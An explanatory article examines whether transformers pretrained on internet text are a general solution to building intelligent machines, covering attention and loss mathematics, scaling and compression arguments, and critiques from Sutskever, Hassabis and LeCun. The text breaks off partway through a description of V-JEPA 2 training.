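# Is the Transformer Trained on Internet Text a General Solution? The Case, the Evidence and the Limits

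## The recipe and three claims of generality

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and their developers mostly follow one recipe. They train a transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, much of it from the internet. Then they extend it to handle longer inputs, images and other data, and train it further on questions and tasks.

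Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI built with this recipe, can write a compiler, edit a video from raw clips and design a small computer chip, according to its launch announcement (Kimi, 2026). Researchers disagree about whether such breadth makes the recipe a general solution to building intelligent machines, partly because they use the word "general" in different ways. It can describe the network design, the training on text, or the much bolder idea that the recipe only needs to be scaled up.

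### From text to a prediction

A network computes with numbers, so the text has to become numbers first. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of rarer words or punctuation marks. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the neighboring pair that occurs most often, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of numbers set during training. In the base version of the paper's model, each vector has 512 numbers.

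The vectors alone don't encode word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would give the network the same set of vectors. The 2017 design therefore adds a second vector to each token's vector, which encodes the token's position using sine and cosine waves of different frequencies.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately.

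For attention, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key (multiply the matching entries and add them up) gives a score for how much the second token should contribute to the first. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The token's output is the average of the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

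Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where dₖ is the length of each query and key.

If each word in "The ferry leaves at noon" is one token, the scaled scores of "at" against "The", "ferry", "leaves" and itself might be 0, 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises e to each score, which gives 1, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their sum. The weights are about 0.08, 0.61, 0.22 and 0.08, so the output for "at" draws mostly on "ferry". The word "noon", which the model has to predict, contributes nothing because a mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero.

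Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing with the number of entries in the query and key vectors. If those entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance dₖ. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where the gradients, which training uses to adjust the network, become extremely small.

The base model ran eight attention operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer, so that different heads could pick up different relations between words. Some of these relations are visible in the attention weights of the fifth of the six layers that process the source sentence. Many heads there connect the verb "making" with "more difficult" several words later, and two heads focus sharply when the word is "its", apparently to find what the pronoun refers to. A single head scored 0.9 points below the best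 setting on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, and too many heads also lowered translation quality.

The feed-forward part is simpler:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

It expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, replaces the negative ones with zero and compresses the result back to 512. Without the zeroing step, the two matrix multiplications would be equivalent to one, and the extra width would be useless. Many current models split this part into a "mixture of experts", a large set of smaller networks, only a few of which run for each token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (the adjustable numbers in its matrices) but activates only 16 of its 896 experts for each token, which keeps the cost of running it down.

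Both parts add their output to the vector that came in, so each layer revises what earlier layers computed. After the last layer, another matrix and softmax turn the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To write text, a program picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

### What training minimizes

Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, starts with random weights and a great deal of text. At every position the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next, and an algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the right answers. The quantity that training pushes down is the average of minus log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true token:

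Loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of predicted tokens. The names cross-entropy loss and log-perplexity both refer to this average. Suppose a model gives the following probabilities in the ferry sentence, taking "The" as given:

| Text so far | True next token | Probability p | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | ferry | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| The ferry | leaves | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| The ferry leaves | at | 0.50 | 0.69 |
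| The ferry leaves at | noon | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The last column adds up to 9.21, and dividing by four gives a loss of 2.30. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, which here is 10. This means the model was about as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among ten equally likely tokens. If more training raised the probability of "noon" from 0.10 to 0.40, the loss would fall to 1.96 and the perplexity to about 7.1. Confident errors raise the loss sharply. A single true token given a probability of one in ten thousand would add 9.21 to the total, as much as the whole sentence.

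The same sum also measures how well the model compresses the text. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, takes the logarithm to base 2, so the total is the fewest bits needed to store the text for someone who has the same model. The four tokens above would need about 13.3 bits. A model that predicts the text better needs fewer bits, which is why some researchers describe pretraining as training a compressor.

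GPT-1, OpenAI's first model of this type, reached a perplexity of 18.4 per token on its corpus of books, which is a loss of about 2.9. Guessing at random from its vocabulary would have given a perplexity of about 40,000. These figures can be compared only between models tested on the same text split into the same tokens, because a tokenizer that cuts words into smaller pieces makes each piece easier to predict. Lower perplexity also doesn't always mean better performance on a task. Vaswani and colleagues trained their model to make less confident predictions, which worsened its perplexity but improved its translations.

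Developers still watch this loss closely. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses the log-perplexity that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed set of its own code held out for testing. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict this loss from model size, data or computation.

### From base model to assistant

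Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may produce more questions, as in an exam paper, because both are plausible continuations. Developers use post-training, the general name for all training after pretraining, to make the model answer reliably.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the full training pipeline of a fairly small model. The developers pretrained it on 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code, continued with a selected mixture heavy in science and reasoning, and then extended its maximum input from 4,000 tokens to 64,000. Three kinds of post-training followed. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers, still by predicting the next token. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other.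 In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The balance between these stages varies. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model that Moonshot pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens and then trained by having it act in real and artificial environments. In *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of a Korean model trained twelve specialist models in different domains, then taught a single model to reproduce all their skills.

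A trained model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. GPT-1 was trained on sequences of 512 tokens, while Kimi K3 has a window of a million. A model can often do a new task from an instruction or a few examples in its window, an ability called in-context learning, which GPT-3 made famous in 2020. In-context learning does not change the model's weights, so the model loses what it learned once that text is no longer in the window, unless someone puts it back in.

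Models can also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can build on results it could not have computed in a single pass. A model can depend heavily on this written record. Kimi warns that the quality of K3's output may become highly unstable if the software around it fails to pass back the model's earlier thinking.

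### From translation to foundation models

The transformer began as a translation system. Most earlier language networks were recurrent. They processed a sentence one token at a time and carried a running state forward, so each step had to wait for the one before. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and relied on attention, which connects any two positions directly and processes all positions of a training text at once. This suits graphics chips, although the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. After three and a half days of training on eight chips, the larger version scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, more than two points above the best earlier systems. They trained it on about 4.5 million sentence pairs, with no pretraining.

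OpenAI added the pretraining a year later, in 2018, when Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books (*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*). They then fine-tuned this model, GPT-1, on labeled examples for each of twelve language tasks, adding little more than one output layer per task. GPT-1 beat the best earlier systems, many of them designed for a single task, on nine of the twelve. In 2019 OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* reported that the next model, GPT-2, could do rudimentary reading comprehension, translation and summarization without training for those tasks. In August 2021 a research center at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" for any model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The term does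 not specify a network design or a kind of data, but most foundation models have been transformers.

### Three claims

The **architecture claim** is that one network design can learn any kind of data that can be written as a sequence of tokens. A program can turn an image into a sequence by cutting it into patches, and sound recordings and robot movements can be converted too. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer already proposed extending it to images, audio and video. It also reports a small test of breadth, in which the model was trained from scratch on about 40,000 sentences to draw grammatical trees. With little tuning for the task, it scored 91.3 out of 100, compared with 91.7 for the best system trained on the same sentences. Current developers go much further. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing image tokens with text from early in pretraining, instead of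 attaching vision to a nearly finished text model.

What counts as "one design" has become less clear, though. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that Moonshot's earlier trillion-weight model used ordinary attention in every layer, while most layers of Kimi K3 use a substitute called Kimi Delta Attention. Ordinary attention stores a key and a value for every earlier token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes another model that adopted the substitute, explains that it keeps a memory of fixed size instead. For each new token, it looks up what the memory holds under that token's key, compares this with the new value and writes in the difference, while older contents fade. Both the Alice model and Solar Open 2 use three layers with a fixed-size memory for each layer of ordinary attention, and Solar's developers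 say this saves about three quarters of the memory and computation.

These hybrids bring back a form of the recurrence that the 2017 paper removed. An architecture claim limited to the 2017 network is therefore already a poor description of some of the strongest open models. A looser claim, about stacks of layers that mix information across tokens and then transform each token separately, fits all of them but is less specific, since many possible networks meet that description.

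The **pretraining claim** is that pretraining on broad text gives abilities that serve most tasks with little further training. Radford and colleagues set out to find a "universal representation that transfers with little adaptation". They tested how much pretraining contributed by transferring only some of the pretrained layers to a new task. Every additional layer helped, by up to 9 percent on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. But on a similar test with only 2,490 labeled examples, their model, GPT-1, reached 56 percent, below the 61.7 percent of an older recurrent network trained on several tasks together.

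In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a much stronger version of the claim, arguing that the many methods in modern AI are mostly ways of "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. This is hard to test because "little further training" can cover very different amounts. GPT-1 needed about three passes over a labeled dataset, while Kimi K2 went through several stages of post-training. A skill that appears only at the end of those stages might come largely or only slightly from the original text.

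The **sufficiency claim** is that enlarging the recipe, with longer contexts and more kinds of data, is enough to match people at every task without a new learning principle. Reinforcement learning does not count as new, because developers already use it routinely in post-training. People who reject the claim usually think the recipe lacks sample efficiency, a good enough world model, or continual learning. A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less data or experience to reach a given level of skill. A world model is an internal representation that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience gathered after deployment.

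Evidence for one of these claims is often presented as evidence for another, but one can be true while another is false. Suppose a laboratory collects billions of readings from a new kind of chemical sensor. A transformer trained on the readings alone might learn to predict them very well, much as the 2017 model learned translation from sentence pairs alone, and the architecture claim requires no more than that. Pretraining on internet text might not help at all, because nothing on the internet resembles the readings. If most useful tasks were like this, the architecture claim would be true and the pretraining claim false.

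Suppose a company uses an AI assistant in its accounts department. Pretraining has covered bookkeeping, tax rules and business email so well that the assistant needs only light post-training and handles most of the work from the first day. A person who starts the same week is slower, but learns which suppliers invoice twice and which manager wants a phone call, and after a year seldom repeats a mistake. The assistant's weights stay fixed, so it has to rely on notes that fit in its context window. The job would be no objection to the sufficiency claim if longer windows and more training data kept narrowing the gap between the assistant and the experienced employee until it closed. If the gap stayed open however large the model and its window became, the sufficiency claim would be false, though the pretraining claim would still hold for most of the job.

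## The case that the recipe is general

The belief that the recipe only needs to be scaled up rests on an argument about prediction. Text records what its writers saw, knew and worked out, so a network that predicts text well enough has to model whatever produced it. Larger networks trained on more text predict better, so they should keep gaining abilities, including ones nobody designed. This argument became prominent around 2020, but it builds on an older observation about which methods in AI research last.

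### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

The observation comes from Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI and found the same pattern several times. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first but later held them back, and methods that used more computation overtook them. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same happened in Go 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

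Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. A researcher who assumes that computing power will stay constant has to rely on human knowledge, but over a slightly longer period far more computing power becomes available, and the methods that can use it do better. Search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

None of this is specific to text prediction. The essay doesn't discuss transformers or large language models, and someone who wants machines to learn from their own experience can cite it just as well. Sutton wants systems that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and the internet is largely a record of what people have already discovered.

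Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) made a more specific prediction. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that scales and works much the same way everywhere, they need only train ever larger versions on varied data, and sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data at once. Branwen compares this to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain. In the weak form, which the essay attributes to DeepMind, researchers also need very large networks but will have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece. The present dispute over the sufficiency claim is close to the disagreement between these two forms.

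### Why prediction might require understanding

Branwen describes a model as learning ever subtler regularities in text during training, and gives rough figures for how many bits per character it still needs at each stage.

| Bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: every character is equally likely |
| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling, punctuation and plurals |
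| Just under 3 | Which words tend to appear together |
| About 2 | Word order, so that sentences start to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Pronouns and genres, enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | As much as a human predictor |

The later steps reduce the loss only slightly. In one of the essay's examples, Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things, and a model that doesn't understand pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she". A blind guess adds one bit of loss, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters, although any reader would spot the wrong pronoun at once. Remembering whether a character is alive or dead reduces the loss far less. Branwen concludes that the last fraction of a bit is the most valuable, since a model that has already learned spelling and stock phrases can improve further only by getting causes, intentions and logic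 right.

*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents the same idea through an invented "Believer", who debates an invented "Skeptic". The Believer argues that predicting the next paragraph of *The Selfish Gene* requires understanding the gene-centered view of evolution, and that predicting how an argument in a physics textbook continues requires understanding the physics. The Believer adds that training on code makes models better at reasoning in ordinary language, which suggests that they extract some structure common to both.

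Researchers have tested whether networks model what produced their data, with mixed results. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on rival approaches to AI, describes two experiments. In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The network came to represent the board in its internal activity and used this representation to play. In a later study, transformers learned to predict turn-by-turn driving directions in New York City almost perfectly, but their internal map was full of nonsensical routes and physical impossibilities. A wrong map can still give correct directions for the trips people usually take. The premise therefore requires that the data contain enough unusual cases to penalize a wrong model, and that training go on long enough for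 those cases to matter, which its supporters often leave out.

### Prediction as compression

Pachocki's version of the argument relies on prediction and compression being interchangeable, which a small code can illustrate. Suppose a weather station records sun on half of all days, rain on a quarter, and snow and fog on an eighth each. A code with four codewords of equal length needs two bits per day. A better code writes 0 for sun, 10 for rain, 110 for snow and 111 for fog, and needs 1.75 bits per day on average. The length of each codeword is minus log₂ of the probability of the weather it represents. Anyone who sees a three-bit codeword in an efficient code can also work backwards and infer a probability of one in eight.

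Learning more about the weather shortens the file further. If snow follows snow half the time, a code that uses yesterday's weather can use one bit for the second snowy day instead of three. Real probabilities are rarely neat fractions like 1/2 or 1/8, so programs use arithmetic coding, which encodes the whole message as a single number. Greene notes that on long sequences this method comes within a couple of bits of the theoretical minimum.

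Barry (2026), in *Can gzip be a language model?*, tried the conversion in the other direction, using a compressor to generate text. Gzip is an ordinary file compressor with no neural network. It saves space by finding repeats in the last 32 kilobytes of data. Barry primed it with Shakespeare and searched for the continuations that compressed best. The output contained speakers' names and fragments of plausible phrasing, mixed with broken words.

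*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Pass, 2026) shows mathematically that the equivalence between prediction and compression has a limit. It holds for compressors that preserve order, meaning that if one text sorts before another, so does its compressed version. Such a compressor can be converted into a next-token predictor, and vice versa, with almost the same error. For compressors that don't preserve order, the equivalence fails if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as cryptographers generally assume. The equivalence still covers language models, because they are next-token predictors.

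Pachocki thinks that the techniques behind modern AI's different capabilities, which from a distance look like ordinary software engineering, mostly harness what training the compressor has already created. He therefore sees tracking that training as the key to understanding progress, and proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity and build shared safety standards around that measure. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly says that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it.

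Some evidence links compression to ability. Pass cites earlier experiments in which models that compressed text better also scored higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki reports that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. He also reports that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity at all, so perplexity leaves out the benefit of written reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, estimates that it leaves out at least half of what makes a model capable, because OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while its models improved through later training.

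Ivanov estimated this for reasoning models with downloadable weights in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models whose base versions had equal perplexity, scores on a broad capability index still rose 52 percent as fast as the scores of the best such models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. Pachocki could answer that developers are getting better at harnessing the same underlying intelligence, but harnessing would then account for about half the progress, which is more than the word suggests.

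Patel's Skeptic makes the more basic objection that the ability to compress is part of intelligence but the compressed result is not. Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and having the finished theory would not have made him more intelligent. In a language model, the training algorithm does the compressing and the weights are the result. Good weights are therefore evidence about the algorithm, but they are little evidence about whether the finished model can find new regularities on its own.

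### GPT-3

The best early evidence that a model could pick up new patterns after training came in May 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3. OpenAI kept the earlier GPT design almost unchanged and mainly made the model larger. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Training it took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Branwen put this at only twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program.

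GPT-1 needed fine-tuning for each task. With GPT-3, the user wrote a few solved examples into the input, followed by an unsolved one, and let the model continue. For example, if the input listed three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word alone, the most likely continuation would be a French word. OpenAI called this kind of in-context learning "few-shot".

GPT-3 could translate, unscramble anagrams and do arithmetic this way. By OpenAI's figures, it answered 65 percent of a set of analogy questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, correctly, while the average applicant had scored 57 percent. It added two-digit numbers nearly perfectly and three-digit numbers correctly about 80 percent of the time, but it got only about 9 percent of five-digit sums right.

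The arithmetic matters for the argument because there are too many sums to memorize. Five-digit numbers alone form 8.1 billion pairs. Branwen argues that a network will memorize sums early in training, when that is the easiest way to reduce the loss, but that as examples accumulate, a short procedure for adding becomes the most compact way to fit them. GPT-3 had evidently got partway to such a procedure. It did better than any plausible table of memorized sums, but its accuracy dropped sharply at five digits, which would not happen to a model with a reliable procedure. Part of the trouble was tokenization, which split numbers into awkward pieces.

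Before GPT-3, Branwen found no flaw in the logic of the case for pretraining but was still unconvinced. Theorists know of algorithms that could solve any problem if run on a computer larger than the universe, and text prediction might have been just as impractical. It might have needed more text than exists, or a network might have kept absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. Branwen expected the gains from size to start shrinking by about 100 billion weights. GPT-3 was well past that size, yet its performance still followed the predicted curve, and it could learn from examples in its input although nobody had built that ability in.

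That slowly changed some minds. As of late October 2020, no other laboratory had published a conventional model even a tenth the size of GPT-3. GPT-3 also exposed a gap in the hypothesis, which Branwen acknowledged. The curves forecast the loss, but nobody could say which abilities would appear at which loss. The gap remains. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky making the same complaint about OpenAI's loss chart in November 2026.

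### What scaling needs

The AI researcher Beren Millidge wrote in August 2026 that making a network bigger usually fails, and that five things have to be right first: the objective, the data, the architecture, the training procedure, and the computing systems. The first three correspond to premises of the argument for generality.

The objective has to keep rewarding better models of the data and leave no way to score well without one. Next-token prediction meets this condition for a mathematical reason. If p is the true distribution of the next token and q is the model's prediction, then

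expected loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the randomness in the text itself, which no model can remove. D(p‖q) measures how far the model's predictions are from the true probabilities, and it is zero only when the two are identical. If there are two possible next words and the first occurs 70 percent of the time, a model that assigns it 70 percent has an expected loss of 0.61. The loss rises to 0.69 if the model assigns it 50 percent, and to 0.76 if it assigns it 90 percent. With other objectives, it is easier to score well without learning the intended task. For example, a program that sorts pictures of cows from pictures of camels can score well by checking for sand.

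This rules out shortcuts to a perfect score, but a network can still lower its loss by memorizing phrases and learning surface correlations. The New York directions show how well this can work. The premise that prediction cannot be faked is therefore strictly true only of perfect prediction.

The data must have structure that is learnable but hard to exhaust. Random numbers have no patterns to learn, and a simple dataset has too few. Natural text meets both conditions because its patterns range from common to very rare, and it mentions the same things many times in different words. Millidge compares a model to a telescope, with size as the aperture and training time as the exposure time. A larger model or longer training picks up fainter patterns in the data.

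The architecture should assume little about its input. The feed-forward network can approximate almost any function of a single vector, and neither it nor attention has a built-in concept of a word. A convolutional network, by contrast, assumes that neighboring inputs belong together, which suits images and sound but is rarely useful for language. Millidge suspects that the transformer is just the first of many designs that are general enough and train efficiently in parallel. That would explain why the hybrids in current models also work, and it would mean that the recipe's success depends less on the transformer itself than its fame suggests.

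The remaining two conditions are engineering, but they explain why nobody discovered scaling sooner. A large training run stalls or becomes unstable without a suitable optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), and bugs that hardly matter in a small model can ruin a large one.

Millidge's account supports the premises but undercuts the usual conclusion. A model learns its dataset, which may not be what the developer wants. When models were weak, getting better at predicting web pages also made them better at mathematics. As models improve, more of the remaining loss comes from bloggers' odd word choices and celebrity gossip, so reducing it improves their mathematics less. Developers have responded by filling the training data with mathematics, code and purpose-made examples, and Millidge thinks that enlarging models on ordinary web text has played a relatively small part in recent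 progress. If so, larger training runs keep adding abilities partly because people keep choosing which abilities the data should cover, which the strong scaling hypothesis implied would be unnecessary.

### From predicting writers to matching them

The argument still has to show that a model that predicts text can do what the writers of that text could. Branwen reasons that if a model predicted every string of text as well as a person, it could by definition replace people in any job that consists of writing text. But by 2023 Patel's Skeptic was pointing out that models beat people at predicting the next token, and models were not replacing people at most work.

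The two statements are compatible because one is about every string and the other is about an average. Over a page of text, a model might save 20 bits by recalling names and set phrases that a person would miss, and lose 2 bits by failing to follow the argument. It would then beat the person by 18 bits without being able to follow the argument. *tufazip* (Tommy He, 2026) used a transformer with only 163 million weights to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105.39 million, including everything needed to unpack them. That is 0.84 bits per byte, within the range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character that Claude Shannon estimated from human guesses in 1951, although the comparison favors the network because the Wikipedia file is full of repetitive formatting code. Yet nobody would expect a model of that size to write a decent encyclopedia article. An average loss at the human level is therefore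 weak evidence of human ability, even if the reasoning about a perfect predictor is sound.

In August 2025 Millidge argued that even a perfect predictor would disappoint, because pretraining pushes a model toward the actual distribution of internet text, which contains no superhuman work. If a model could solve the problem of making advanced AI safe, and someone prompted it with "The solution to alignment is:", the correct prediction would still be a remark about how hard the problem is, since that is what people write. Presenting the prompt as an excerpt from a 2050 textbook doesn't help, because on today's internet such a text is most likely fiction or a discussion of prompting. Better prediction might even make things worse by training away a lucky overgeneralization, much as children stop saying "goed" once they learn "went".

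One reply, from the pseudonymous essayist Janus, is that a system able to predict everyone would be more formidable than anyone it predicts, because it learns from the structure of the world behind all the texts together. Some text is also harder to predict than it was to write. A chemist can copy a melting point from a thermometer, but a model must have learned some chemistry to predict the number before seeing it.

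Millidge accepts that combining so much knowledge should yield discoveries, but doubts that prediction will bring them out. A model that has an answer will write it only if it is a likely continuation of the prompt, and a prompt that makes it likely might have to contain most of the answer. For many questions, several explanations can also fit everything people have written. Scientists choose between them by running experiments, which a model in pretraining cannot do.

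They disagree most directly about truth. Branwen argues that a model saves bits by learning the truth, which keeps predicting well because there is one truth but many errors. Millidge thinks this works early on but stops when the remaining gains come from modeling exactly how people are wrong. Both effects are probably real. Which one dominates depends on the subject, and Branwen's should be stronger in arithmetic, where mistakes are scattered, than in politics or medicine, where many people make the same ones.

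The reply that has mattered most in practice is to change the data. Millidge describes reinforcement learning as prediction on a dataset that keeps updating, because the model's own best attempts become the new data. The ceiling then depends on which attempts a checker can recognize as good, rather than on what people have written. Formal proofs can be checked almost perfectly, and models have now proved theorems that no human had proved. This reply preserves the sufficiency claim, which allows for reinforcement learning, but gives up the older hope that predicting the internet would be enough. In fields where answers can't be checked easily, the claim depends on skills carrying over from fields where they can.

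## The case for new ingredients or a replacement

Researchers who doubt that scaling up the recipe is enough fall into two groups. One would keep the recipe and add one or two missing ideas. The other would replace it with a system built on a new training objective, or on an agent's own experience instead of human text. Investors have backed both groups. Ilya Sutskever, Yann LeCun and David Silver each left a leading AI company and raised at least a billion dollars for a new company.

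### Sutskever on generalization

Sutskever is an unlikely critic of scaling. He worked on AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that showed what larger networks and more data could do, and later co-founded OpenAI. He now leads Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion but had not released a model when Patel interviewed him in November 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever*).

He began by asking why models did so well on hard tests when their economic effect lagged far behind their scores and they made strange mistakes. For example, a model asked to fix a bug would introduce a second one, and when the user pointed that out, it would bring back the first.

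Sutskever explained this by comparing two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through every problem available and becomes one of the best. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel thought the second would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He thinks models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every contest problem, generate variations and train on all of them. Developers also tend to choose reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the published tests, so scores rise faster than ability elsewhere. He thinks the underlying weakness is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

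One objection is that the second student had a head start, since evolution may have done for people what pretraining does for models. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement. He suspects that at five he could recognize cars well enough to drive. But nobody's distant ancestors needed algebra or programming, and people still learn these quickly and reliably, which suggests that they have a better general way of learning. This is an argument against inherited knowledge of particular subjects, but it doesn't show that pretraining could never produce a good general learner, and in-context learning is at least a small step in that direction.

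Sutskever named one ingredient that would help, a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well things are going. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. A chess player who loses a piece, by contrast, knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever suspects that emotions help people make such estimates, and recalled a patient who lost all emotion after brain damage. The patient stayed articulate and could solve puzzles, but needed hours to choose socks. Even so, Sutskever thinks a value function only saves time, because reinforcement learning could reach the same results without one. He said he had ideas about the deeper missing principle but would not discuss them, so outsiders can't test the most important part of his view.

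The best reply is that practice can make up for poor generalization. As Patel suggested, pretraining may amount to 10,000 hours of practice in every subject at once, and a developer can train a model once and then copy it. The new theorems show that even an inefficient learner can overtake everyone in a field that has enough problems and a reliable way to check answers. Sutskever's objection therefore matters most for skills that nobody can practice in advance, such as the habits of a particular company. This is why he wants a different kind of system, like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job by doing it.

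### Hassabis's even odds

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, is closer to the defenders of the recipe. In *Demis Hassabis*, an April 2026 interview with Y Combinator, he said that pretraining, training on human feedback and chain of thought would almost certainly be part of the final design for artificial general intelligence. By that he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He thought there was about a 50 percent chance that one or two big ideas were still missing, and doubted that more than two were. In an earlier interview, which CMSWire republished, he had leaned toward thinking new breakthroughs would be necessary.

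The gaps he lists are continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and consistency. He is most concrete about memory. A context window is like a person's working memory, but far larger, and developers currently put everything into it, including unimportant or wrong information. Finding the relevant part takes computation even if the storage is perfect. Live video, recorded naively, fills a million tokens in about 20 minutes. At that rate, an assistant that recorded its owner's life for 16 hours a day would collect about 1.4 billion tokens in a month. The brain is more selective. It replays important episodes during sleep and integrates them with existing knowledge. DeepMind borrowed the idea of replay for its Atari-playing program in 2013.

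Hassabis also proposed a test of creativity. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, became famous in 2016 for a move that no expert expected, but he wants a system that could invent Go. The system would be told only to create a beautiful game whose rules take five minutes to learn, that takes lifetimes to master and that can be played in an afternoon. He said current systems clearly can't do this, but added that the fault might lie with their users, and that a sufficiently creative person might be able to do it with today's models.

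That qualification weakens the 50 percent estimate. Hassabis allows that existing techniques might be enough "with some innovation", but nobody has defined where incremental innovation ends and a big idea begins. Two people could see the same advance in memory and disagree about whether it was a big idea. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he shortened his forecast for artificial general intelligence from three to five years to two to three years, which is consistent with needing either incremental innovation or a big idea.

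Hassabis rejects the stronger criticisms. Sutskever calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and thinks AI has since returned to an age of research, when making everything 100 times larger would help but not transform AI. Hassabis answered in January that "we never left the age of research", according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). He also said, in a remark aimed at LeCun, that it is clearly wrong to call transformers a dead end.

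### Predicting representations instead of data

Turing Award winner LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he thinks large language models are a dead end. He wants to replace the recipe's training objective.

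LeCun's argument starts from the fact that some parts of a scene are easier to predict than others. In a video of a ball rolling across a field, a model can predict the ball's path fairly well, but not the exact position of every blade of grass. A model that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on the grass. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, instead predicts an abstract representation of the missing part of the scene, which can leave out the grass.

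Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the largest early test, which LeCun and others ran at Meta. Training goes through these steps:

1. A program cuts a video clip into small blocks, each 16 pixels high, 16 wide and two frames long, and drops some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns each remaining block into a vector.
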